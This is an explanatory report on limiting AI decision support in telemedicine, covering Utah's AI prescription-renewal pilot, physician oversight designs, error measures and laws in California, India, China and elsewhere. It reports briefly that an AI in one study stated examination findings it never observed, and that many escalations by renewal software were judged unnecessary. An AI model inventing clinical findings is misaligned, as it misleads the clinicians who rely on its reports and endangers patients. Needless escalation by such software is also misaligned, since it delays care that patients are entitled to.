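# Limiting AI decision support in telemedicine to defined cases, with clinicians making the final decision

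## What the limit is and how telemedicine uses AI

Telemedicine is clinical care at a distance, by video, telephone or text, or through images and forms that a clinician reads later. Telemedicine services use AI to interview patients, summarize what they report, suggest a diagnosis or treatment and, in a few places, issue a prescription. Decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a specific patient to help the clinician make a decision. Some health services and regulators allow AI in remote care only for specified kinds of cases and require a licensed clinician to make or approve every decision.

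### One renewal, from login to pharmacy

Telemedicine can use AI to handle prescription renewals. For example, a hypothetical patient in Utah has taken the blood pressure drug lisinopril for three years and has four tablets left. Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to handle this kind of renewal request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps.

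The patient opens an account, acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with AI, and verifies her identity through an outside service. She photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photo and checks the name against her verified identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds American dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it hands the case to a clinician, which is called escalation.

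The patient then answers questions on eight topics: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, new side effects, other medicines that could interact with it, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. For lisinopril, the important answers might be that the patient has a dry cough, gets dizzy on standing, takes a potassium supplement or is pregnant. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the request. An approved prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy labeled as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can still refer it to a physician.

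AI does four jobs along this route. It gathers the history, interprets it (this cough may be a side effect), recommends an action (renew or escalate), and can carry out the action by sending the prescription. The final decision is the act that commits a patient to a diagnosis, treatment, prescription or discharge. Here, it is the approval that releases the prescription. A service can let the software give that approval or require a clinician to give it.

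Gathering information and interpreting it are harder to separate than they appear in the list. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, g-AMIE, that takes a patient's history by text chat. Partway through, it lists possible diagnoses and selects its remaining questions to distinguish between them. A physician who later reads the transcript sees answers only to the questions the software asked.

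### Which cases, and whose decision

A case category is a defined set of patients, conditions and actions for which a service may use the AI. Doctronic's category is fairly narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it covers about 190 common maintenance drugs and excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI may renew a prescription but may not start or change one. A rule about who approves the renewal is a separate limit, and a service can have either limit without the other.

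Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, offers a remote service that hardly limits which cases the AI handles but leaves the decision to a clinician. The AI asks about 25 questions in five minutes and covers 220 conditions, from acne to stroke. Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations* explains that the list of conditions the patient sees is not a diagnosis, and that a provider takes over from there. The Penda clinics, which see patients in person, limit the AI's use even less. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the AI there reviews every visit, while clinicians make all final decisions.

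Utah's pilot would do the reverse in its later phases, keeping the AI to a narrow list of cases but not having a clinician approve each one. A general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain has neither a defined list of cases nor a clinician making the final decision.

The two limits guard against different failures. Limiting AI to defined cases can exclude those that depend on a blood test nobody has done, where a physician's approval would do little good. A physician's review can catch a change in a patient's circumstances that makes a drug unsuitable, even if it is on a carefully chosen list.

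### When the clinician looks

In prior review, a clinician approves or changes the AI's output before it affects the patient. g-AMIE works this way and may not give the patient individual medical advice. It writes a structured note and a draft message, and a primary care physician edits them and authorises the message, or follows up with the patient directly. In retrospective review, a clinician checks the output after it has taken effect, either in every case or only in a sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter from two state agencies, describes all of these as successive phases: approval before the prescription goes out, review soon after, then random sampling.

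Clinicians make the final decision in each case only if they review it before the AI's decision takes effect. Suppose the patient on lisinopril tells the AI that she is pregnant, which is a reason to stop the drug, and the AI renews it anyway. A physician who reads the case beforehand can refuse the renewal. If the review comes two days later, the physician can still call her and cancel the remaining supply, but she may already have taken several tablets on the AI's decision. If the service samples 5% of renewals, there is a 95% chance that no clinician reads her case. Later checks are still useful for quality control, because they measure how the system performs and can expose a pattern of errors that a reviewer working case by case would miss.

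Approval beforehand can also be a formality. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that human review may not give meaningful protection if it is nominal, delayed or unable to change the recommendation. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said the pilot's first phase had doctors in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work". A reviewer in that position depends on what the software collected and is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

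The software's refusals also need attention. Under the Doctronic agreement, if the software cannot verify a patient's identity or medicine bottle, she gets an apology and the email address for technical support. She does not get her drug, and no clinician has considered whether she can safely go without it.

### What remote care lacks

A clinician on a video call can't press on a patient's abdomen or listen to their chest, but some examination is possible if the patient does the pressing. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can direct this kind of examination. Ten medical residents acted as patients in 120 simulated video consultations, split evenly between three primary care physicians, Google's AI co-clinician and two other AI systems. On remote physical examination, the co-clinician earned 51% of the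 available marks and the physicians 73%. On red flags, the warning signs of serious illness, the scores were 67% and 87%. The two tied on triage, the judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. The residents scored the consultations themselves and knew when they were talking to a human, which may have biased the results. The AI scores are for models from the winter of 2025–26.

In that study, the AI sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the way the case was going. A physician who approves a plan from a written note cannot tell these findings from real ones.

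Records are another gap, because a dispensing record shows only what the pharmacy handed over. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a full health record may add kidney function and other laboratory trends, blood pressure measured in a clinic, new diagnoses, and notes showing that a doctor stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. For someone on lisinopril, almost every one of these could change the answer. The office accepts that such history matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

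The General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, expects online pharmacies to check customers' identities and to flag multiple accounts used by one person, or orders under different names with the same payment details. Its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) also covers information that patients supply about themselves, such as blood pressure readings, which there may be clinical reasons to verify independently.

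These gaps affect the choice of cases. The British guidance names medicines that a prescriber should not supply on a questionnaire alone, including antimicrobials, drugs liable to misuse, drugs that require a physical examination, and drugs for conditions that need continuing monitoring, such as diabetes, asthma and heart conditions. For long-term conditions, the prescriber must confirm the patient's history through another source, such as the patient's own doctor or clinical records. Doctronic's list contains many drugs for those same conditions. It also includes propranolol, which the British regulator singles out for its danger in overdose. Utah's check of dispensing records confirms the drug and dose but not the history, so the two regulators have set different limits.

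As far as anyone can tell, these gaps rarely harm patients. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) examines 95 British safety incidents, nearly all from telephone calls, and describes such incidents as extremely rare. Most of the cases came from complaints and legal claims, so they help explain why incidents happen but can't show how often. Patients with complex existing conditions, heart or abdominal emergencies, vague symptoms or difficulty communicating seemed especially vulnerable. In one case, whose details the researchers altered for privacy, a woman 28 weeks pregnant reported leaking urine. The call handler put her in the wrong category from the start by following a set of questions for urinary problems, and the clinician who spoke to her next also failed to realise that her waters had broken.

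### Measuring the AI's errors

Four measures describe how well a system sorts cases. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 renewal requests, 50 of which are unsafe to renew without a clinician's attention.

| Invented example | Unsafe to renew | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI approves | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the AI escalates (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of safe requests that it approves (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of escalations that were necessary (45 of 140, or 32%). Negative predictive value is the share of approvals that were safe (855 of 860, or 99.4%). Although the negative predictive value is high, the five unsafe requests that the AI approved are a tenth of all unsafe requests.

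Predictive values depend on the share of incoming requests that are unsafe. Suppose the service narrows its category so that only 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, while sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. The AI now misses one unsafe request instead of five. But it escalates 108 requests to catch nine, so clinicians review eleven safe requests for every unsafe one. A vendor's predictive values are therefore of little use to a service with a different mix of patients.

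All four measures require someone to know which requests were truly unsafe. Services often report concordance instead, the share of cases in which the clinician agrees with the AI. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so if a laboratory result was missing, they could agree with the AI and both be wrong.

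### Reasons for the limit, and its costs

The safety argument is that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgment, even when it looks routine. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this argument in a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. It said each refill calls for a fresh review of dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking for a renewal, which means someone has to work out whether the drug is the cause.

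But the board describes renewal as it ought to happen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that in practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. The objection is a good one, though the office concedes that the pharmacist sees the patient at the counter and may remember her, which partly answers it.

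Accountability is the second reason for the limit. Diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities, and Vedadi and colleagues built their system to keep a licensed professional answerable for them. A physician who approves a bad renewal can lose their licence, a penalty that cannot apply to software. Accountability also affects trust. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI care company Counsel Health, argued in the Los Angeles Times that deposit insurance made people trust banks enough to use them, and that medical AI needs a comparable basis for trust. He wants independent evidence of safety, a uniform federal standard and a clear path to accountability, but opposes outright restriction.

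He argues against tight limits on the grounds that many Americans are choosing between AI and nothing. Delay also harms patients. Medical Economics (2026) gave the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of stroke or heart attack. Prior review lengthens the wait whenever no clinician is free. It also takes up clinicians' time, although Vedadi and colleagues found that overseeing g-AMIE took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. Cautious software can also escalate cases needlessly, and Utah's reviewing physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations unnecessary.

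The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that about 10% to 25% of American adults, and 22% of adults in Utah, have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing doses, including side effects and forgetting, so it cannot be used to estimate how many lives quicker renewals would save. About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

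## Checking which decisions the law reserves to clinicians

A telemedicine service has to know which tasks the law reserves to licensed clinicians before it chooses which cases the AI will support or designs the clinicians' review. These rules usually depend on where the patient is, so a company that treats patients in several states or countries may need different limits on the AI in each.

California's Medical Practice Act, a typical starting point, allows only a licensed natural person to practice medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a July draft of the bill AB 1979 explains that AI therefore may not diagnose or treat a patient, although a physician may use it as a tool. The physician doesn't have to see the patient or talk to her live. Reading a form she filled in hours earlier can be enough if it meets the standard of care, which is the skill and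 care that a reasonably careful physician would show in the same circumstances. A separate provision requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for any prescription.

A California physician could therefore approve the lisinopril renewal from an AI-written summary if a careful colleague would do the same. The older law gives little guidance on how much of the work the AI may do before the physician's approval becomes a formality. Newer rules are meant to settle this by reserving particular acts to clinicians, restricting the cases in which AI may be used, or describing what the clinician has to do.

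### Acts that only a clinician may perform

The Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) bar AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may help a doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a patient, but the doctor must communicate with the patient directly and deliver the final prescription or counseling, either in person or remotely.

The guidelines define counseling as specific advice to a patient, with examples such as food restrictions, the proper use of a hearing aid and new tests to have before the next consultation. By that definition, software that told the patient on lisinopril to get her potassium checked would be counseling her. The guidelines put general health education, such as advice to stop smoking, under a separate heading. The AI rule doesn't mention health education, so a chatbot that explains what high blood pressure is would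 probably be allowed.

Systems like g-AMIE draft the physician's message to the patient, and the guidelines do not specify whether such a message meets the requirement to deliver advice directly. The cautious design would have the physician speak or write to the patient and keep the AI's draft as a private aid.

The penalty falls on the platform. The council can blacklist one that breaks the rules, and then no doctor may use it for telemedicine.

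China's rule is more about who sees the patient and writes the prescription. The National Health Commission's 2022 *Detailed Rules on the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment* require doctors to verify their identity before they see patients online. Neither another person nor AI software may impersonate or replace the doctor. The treating doctor must issue the prescription personally, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

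In Utah's first phase, roughly speaking, the AI fills in the drug, dose and quantity, and a doctor then clicks to approve. This would be risky in China, because the software has arguably generated the prescription before the doctor has done anything. A service there would be safer if the AI organized the patient's history and the doctor wrote the order.

### Cases that remote care may not take on

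India's guidelines also limit which medicines a doctor may prescribe remotely, whether or not AI is involved. The limits depend largely on whether the doctor already knows the patient and can see her.

A follow-up is a consultation with the same doctor, about the same condition, within six months of an in-person visit. It is a first consultation if the patient is new to the doctor, returns after more than six months or has a different condition. A return visit within six months also doesn't count as a follow-up if the patient has new symptoms outside the original condition or the doctor doesn't recall the earlier treatment. The guidelines then sort medicines into four lists.

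| List | First consultation | Follow-up | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | By any means | By any means | Paracetamol, oral rehydration salts, cough lozenges |
| A | By video only | By any means, to continue treatment | Clotrimazole ointment and ciprofloxacin eye drops at a first consultation; refills of enalapril or metformin at a follow-up |
| B | Not allowed | By any means, as an addition to current treatment | Enalapril for a patient whose blood pressure atenolol has not controlled |
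| Prohibited | Not allowed | Not allowed | Morphine, codeine, anticancer drugs |

Enalapril is closely related to lisinopril. In India, a patient who has taken enalapril for three years could get a refill by text message from a doctor who saw her four months ago, but a doctor who has never met her could prescribe only from List O by text. Doctronic's renewal process would therefore break the Indian guidelines in two ways. The guidelines don't allow an AI to prescribe, and having a physician approve each renewal would not fix the problem, because that physician would never have met the patient and would not be on video.

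Software can check most of these conditions because they depend on a date, a drug name and a means of communication, but it can't check whether the doctor remembers the patient. A service would have to ask the doctor each time and be willing to accept "no" as an answer.

The council's board kept the power to change the drug lists at any time. The National Medical Commission has since replaced the council, so a service should get the current lists from the commission and not rely on the 2020 annex.

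China mostly confines online care to follow-up visits. National measures from 2018 bar first visits and restrict online care to patients whom a physical hospital has already diagnosed with certain common or chronic diseases. Under the 2022 rules, the patient supplies records showing a definite diagnosis, and the doctor judges whether the visit qualifies. If the patient's condition has changed, or the doctor decides that this is a first visit, the doctor must end the session and direct the patient to a physical hospital.

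Cities apply these rules through licensing. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024) describe internet hospitals' work as primarily follow-up visits for common or chronic diseases, along with family doctor services under contract. An internet hospital must be backed by a physical institution and stay within that institution's functions. It must also connect its information system to the city's supervision platform, and officials inspect the connection within three months of granting the license. The national rules are labeled "for trial implementation", so it is worth checking for a newer version before building a service around them.

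A follow-up rule requires an examination and a diagnosis to be on record before remote care begins, which supplies some of the information missing from a dispensing record. It does this by excluding people who have no doctor, including many whom Utah's renewal pilot is supposed to help.

Some American states bar AI from providing mental health care directly. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) forbids licensed therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Such communication is unlawful even if a therapist reads every message afterward. The act allows AI to draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them, and to help with scheduling and notes. A Nevada law passed the same year prohibits mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly to patients but allows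 administrative uses.

These bans also affect services that don't offer therapy. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug may say that she stopped taking it because she has felt too low to bother. The software can probably ask a safety question and hand her to a clinician. If it goes on to discuss her mood, it comes closer to the conduct that Illinois bans, so the service needs a rule about where the software stops.

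### How California rewrote the clinician's part

Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote AB 1979, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it, to keep AI from replacing clinical judgment. The bill's wording changed several times, but its aim stayed much the same. The table compares the requirements for health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices in successive versions.

| Version (2026) | Duty concerning the clinician's judgment | Uses of AI that it banned |
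|---|---|---|
| Before April 23 | None separate from the ban | Replacing a licensed professional's judgment; enabling unlicensed people to do licensed work |
| April 23 | Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on the software, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving one | Directing unlicensed staff in licensed work |
| July 2 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment | Directing unlicensed staff in licensed work; independently performing licensed clinical functions |
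| Signed September 30 | Same duty as in July | Same bans as in July |

The word "replace" was hard to apply because almost any useful software spares a clinician some thinking. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text, the earlier wording drew significant opposition. A California Assembly committee proposed the "based solely" test instead.

That test would have applied widely, because the April text defined a clinical decision broadly enough to include educating a patient's family and handing a patient over to another professional. A clinic would have needed to ensure that each of these had some basis other than the software's output. For a renewal, it was unclear whether the patient's own answers would count as another basis if the physician read them only in the AI's summary. Kaiser Permanente, the records company Epic and the American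 Telemedicine Association all opposed the bill at that stage.

CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the official digests of each version of the bill, which show the duty loosening in steps. First, "exercises" independent judgment became "retains the ability to exercise" it. Then the Legislature dropped the "based solely" test and added "reasonable steps". The California Hospital Association had opposed the bill unless amended, and its *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists it as neutral on the amended version.

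The change from "exercises" to "retains the ability" matters most. If a physician approved 100 renewals in an hour without reading any of them, the clinic would have broken the law under the April text because nobody exercised judgment. Under the final text, compliance depends on whether the clinic took reasonable steps to let her exercise it. If she had the time, records and authority to refuse but didn't use them, the clinic may have complied, though she may still have breached the standard of care. The clinic would have a much weaker case if it had set a quota of 100 an hour.

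A 2023 study that Bonta cited in explaining the bill suggests that being able to disagree with a model is not enough. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model advised them, even though they were free to reject its advice. A duty to preserve that freedom would not have prevented the errors, but a duty to ensure that clinicians used it might at least have made the clinic look for the problem.

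The act that the governor signed is weaker than the April text in some ways, but it adds a general ban on AI performing licensed clinical functions by itself. The phrase "reasonable steps" does not qualify that ban.

### What the act means for a telehealth company

The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), places its main duties on health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices, and doesn't name software developers or telehealth platforms. Many American telehealth companies run the technology and contract with a separate medical group that employs or engages the doctors. In that arrangement, the duties would normally fall on the medical group, which will want contract terms that let it comply. A company that offers AI diagnosis directly to consumers without a medical group may fall outside these duties, but it still faces the older ban on practicing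 medicine without a license.

For prescription renewals, the act rules out the later phases of Utah's plan. A covered provider may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person, and prescribing is such a function. The act therefore allows review before a prescription is issued, but it does not appear to allow the AI to issue prescriptions that are reviewed only afterward.

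Other tasks are harder to classify because the act doesn't list licensed functions and relies on other laws to define them. Asking whether a patient has a cough may not need a license, but deciding that the cough is harmless probably does. A company has to review its software task by task with a lawyer who knows the licensing rules. The difficult cases will be questions that combine history-taking with diagnosis, as g-AMIE's do.

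Reminders, notices of updated records and help with finding information are administrative functions that the act does not cover when they involve no professional judgment. Its definition of clinical decision support also excludes booking, but only to the extent that the task does not require a license. Offering a patient with chest pain an appointment next Thursday involves a judgment about how urgently she needs care, even if the software labels the task "scheduling".

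The ban on directing unlicensed staff also affects remote services in which a medical assistant sits with the patient while the physician is elsewhere. The AI may not guide the assistant through any clinical function that requires a license. The act exempts trainees who use such tools in a supervised course of study.

The act also requires reasonable steps but does not define them. A medical group could make a fair case that it has taken them if its physicians see the patient's own answers and the dispensing record beside the AI's recommendation, can change or refuse that recommendation, and have enough time to do so. It would also help to show that physicians who refuse more renewals don't lose pay or shifts. These are inferences from the phrase "retains the ability", and a board or court may ask for more.

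An earlier California law, AB 3030 (2024), requires clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. AB 1979 treats the business behind a health care chatbot as a health care provider under the state's medical confidentiality law, so the business may not sell the patient's information or use it for marketing unless an exception applies.

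The April text would have allowed civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but the final act has no such clause. It puts physicians who violate it under the jurisdiction of their medical board, and lets licensing boards seek a court order when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The boards also keep their other powers. Like most California bills without an urgency clause, the act should take effect on January 1 of the following year, 2027.

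### Utah's exception by contract

Utah can allow by contract some uses of AI that California now forbids. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) creates regulatory mitigation agreements, which permit a company to use an AI product despite a state law or rule that might prevent it. The company signs the agreement with the state's AI policy office and the agencies concerned.

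To qualify, a company must show that it has the technical skill to run the product responsibly and the money to meet its obligations. It must also have a plan for monitoring risks and limit the size and length of the test. The product must offer potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rules. This standard is lower than proof of benefit, which makes sense for an experiment, but it means that patients can learn little from admission about whether the product works. Under the act, participation is not a state endorsement.

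The agreement has to set out where and on whom the company may use the AI, the safeguards, the disclosures to consumers, the reporting duties and the exact relief from the rules. That relief can be permission to do something the rules would otherwise prevent, time to fix violations before penalties apply, or lower civil fines. Every state requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify stays in force. If an agreement lets software approve renewals but does not mention patient privacy, the company still has to follow the state's privacy rules.

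A state contract also cannot waive another state's licensing law or federal law, including the rules on medical devices and controlled substances. If a patient who lives in Salt Lake City requests her renewal from a hotel in Los Angeles, the agreement might not cover the company, so the patient's location belongs among the eligibility checks.

The statute gives the company no immunity from a patient's lawsuit. It does protect the state, which accepts no responsibility for losses that arise from the test.

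An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time, for a maximum of three years. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. So the Utah Medical Licensing Board did not have to prove that the company had broken a rule when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. If a company does break the law or the agreement, the office can remove it immediately, and the usual civil and criminal penalties apply.

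The amended act also allows joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing law applies to a product. They suit a company that believes it is already acting legally but wants the regulator to confirm this in writing. A service that still requires a physician to approve every prescription might need only this kind of agreement.

Utah's method makes the limit easy to tighten, loosen or fit to one product. California's legislature would have to amend a statute to let AI prescribe independently in a clinic, while Utah's office and the relevant agencies can allow it for one company by agreement. Anyone judging a Utah service should read the signed agreement and its amendments, because the statute does not specify which drugs the AI may renew or when a physician must review a renewal.

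### Whether AI should hold a license

A Utah agreement gives one product temporary permission. A license for clinical AI could make that kind of permission a regular legal status, and physicians disagree about whether such a license should exist.

Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that AI should follow a pathway similar to a physician's, according to *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). Physicians complete an internship, a residency and written exams, and keep earning education credits afterward. Under the proposal, AI would likewise need rigorous training before release.

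Comparing software licensing to medical training makes some sense. New medical graduates can't practice alone after passing just one exam, and residents take on more as supervisors see more of their work. A license could likewise limit software to a few kinds of cases under close review, then add others as reviewers see more of its work. A regulator could also suspend the license if the software's performance fell.

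At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, resolved to seek laws under which AI tools work at the direction of the treating physician, and to study proposals for licensing autonomous systems. In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Its announcement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, distinguishes tools that support care from the practice of medicine.

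Some members had wanted to go further. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted in March, proposed model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also proposed a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

Software differs from a physician in ways that matter for licensing. An update can change its behavior overnight, so a license would have to specify which changes require a new assessment. One flaw can also affect every patient who uses the product, while a physician's bad habit affects only that physician's patients. These differences don't show that licensing is impossible, but they suggest that copying the physician's license too closely would leave out some of the most important conditions.

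Some critics of the AMA's position think the physician will become the weaker part of the team. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August 2026 viewpoint in JAMA which argues that, for cognitive medical tasks, AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI. The writers expect AI to be ready for use in perhaps many real-world workflows by 2030. They have a financial interest in the issue, since they include the chief executive of an AI health company and the founder of a venture capital firm. The AMA's members also have an interest, because their work is at stake.

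If they are right about a particular task, a law that requires a physician's approval could make care worse whenever the physician overrules a correct recommendation. The justification for the law would then have to be accountability, or cases where the physician has information the AI lacks. Each task needs its own assessment, because an AI can diagnose well and still lack the records needed for a safe renewal.

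The AMA accepted part of this reasoning in a governance framework, published on October 13, 2026, for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Providers would define what an AI may do and how closely people must oversee it, and revise both as the evidence changes. This resembles Bressman's path to licensure, but the framework is voluntary and lets each provider decide when the AI has earned more authority. It also cannot authorize a California clinic to let AI prescribe alone, however good the clinic's evidence is.

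## Checking what medical device law allows the software to do

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that US states regulate the practice of medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices marketed to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A remote care service must satisfy both state licensing law, which limits what a person may do for a patient, and medical device law, which limits what a company may sell for medical use. Even if a California physician personally approves every lisinopril renewal, the software's maker may have had no right to sell it for that purpose. If the FDA did authorize the software, the clinic would still need the physician.

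Licensing law may require a physician's approval before a prescription is valid. Under American device law, that approval can also help keep the software outside the FDA's authority, because Congress exempted some software that only advises professionals.

### Intended purpose as a legal case category

A device's intended purpose is the use, users and patients its manufacturer offers it for. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks for it in the labeling, instructions and advertising. The intended purpose also covers how the device's output should influence a decision, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, the report of a February 2026 meeting.

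The manufacturer's statement of intended purpose defines a case category with legal force. Suppose a manufacturer offers its software "to licensed clinicians reviewing renewals of oral blood pressure drugs for adults with an established diagnosis". That wording excludes children, first prescriptions and patients who read the output on their own. A telemedicine service can adopt a narrower category, but a wider one goes beyond the use for which the manufacturer has evidence. In the European Union, a business that changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

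Software built on a large language model can easily go beyond its intended purpose, because the model will answer almost any question. Workshop participants, from regulators, the National Health Service (NHS), companies and patient groups, wanted technical barriers to prevent this and thought disclaimers alone were too weak. They also noted that if a regulated product refuses too many questions, patients may turn to a general chatbot that will answer them.

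Numan, an online health provider at the workshop, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device. The company wanted Nu to explain customers' blood test results too. Participants thought that using a person's own medical data this way could bring Nu to the boundary of device law. They thought even advice to walk 10,000 steps a day might be medical rather than lifestyle advice for someone taking an obesity drug.

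The workshop participants also thought that "You have this disease" would probably make the software a device, but "You may have this disease" would not. That distinction is thin in telemedicine, because a worried patient may act on either sentence. The workshop report is not MHRA policy, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the word "may".

### The American exemption for decision support

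The 21st Century Cures Act (2016) removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA updated its interpretation in January 2026 without any change to the statute. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the slides for an FDA briefing, set out the four criteria. To be exempt, the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
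2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

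The transcript of the same briefing, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), pairs products that the agency will not regulate with similar products that it will.

| The FDA leaves alone | The FDA regulates | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours | Too little time for the clinician to consider the basis |
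| Turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnosis | Analyzes the scan to produce the findings | Image analysis |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Possible need for immediate treatment |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Signal analysis |

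The ban on image analysis affects telemedicine because patients send photographs. The FDA applies it to any image acquired for a medical purpose, which probably includes a phone picture of a rash. In October 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI scores photographs of patients' faces to prescribe acne drugs, according to Holland & Knight. That software appears to fail the first criterion even if a physician carefully checks the result. A photograph of a pill bottle is harder to classify because the software only reads the label.

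Readings that patients take at home can also affect whether the software is regulated as a device. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, but generally not isolated ones such as the blood pressure taken at a visit. In the agency's examples, software that analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings, or glucose readings every 30 minutes, fails the first criterion. The agency also regulates a product that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, but on other grounds. A single blood pressure reading that a patient types in with her renewal request is therefore unlikely to change the software's status, but a continuous feed from her watch might.

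The second criterion mainly requires that well-understood and accepted sources support the inputs' relevance to the patient's care. For example, if the heart risk calculator in the table also used genetic data with no established relevance, it would come under FDA oversight.

### Single recommendations, urgency and the basis for advice

Under the third criterion, software may give a clinician a list of options, even a ranked one. If it gives a single specific answer, the FDA regards it as directing the clinician's judgment, and the software fails the criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, which lawyers call enforcement discretion, covers all the products in the left-hand column of the table. They are still legally devices, and the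 FDA could change the policy.

Whether a renewal has only one appropriate answer depends on the patient. For someone with normal blood pressure and no side effects, continuing lisinopril may be the only sensible choice. If the patient's blood pressure is high, a physician could raise the dose, add a second drug or ask whether the patient has been skipping tablets. Displaying only "renew" would then take that choice away from the physician, and the software's maker would have trouble relying on the policy. Listing the alternatives with reasons is safer, and probably more useful to the physician.

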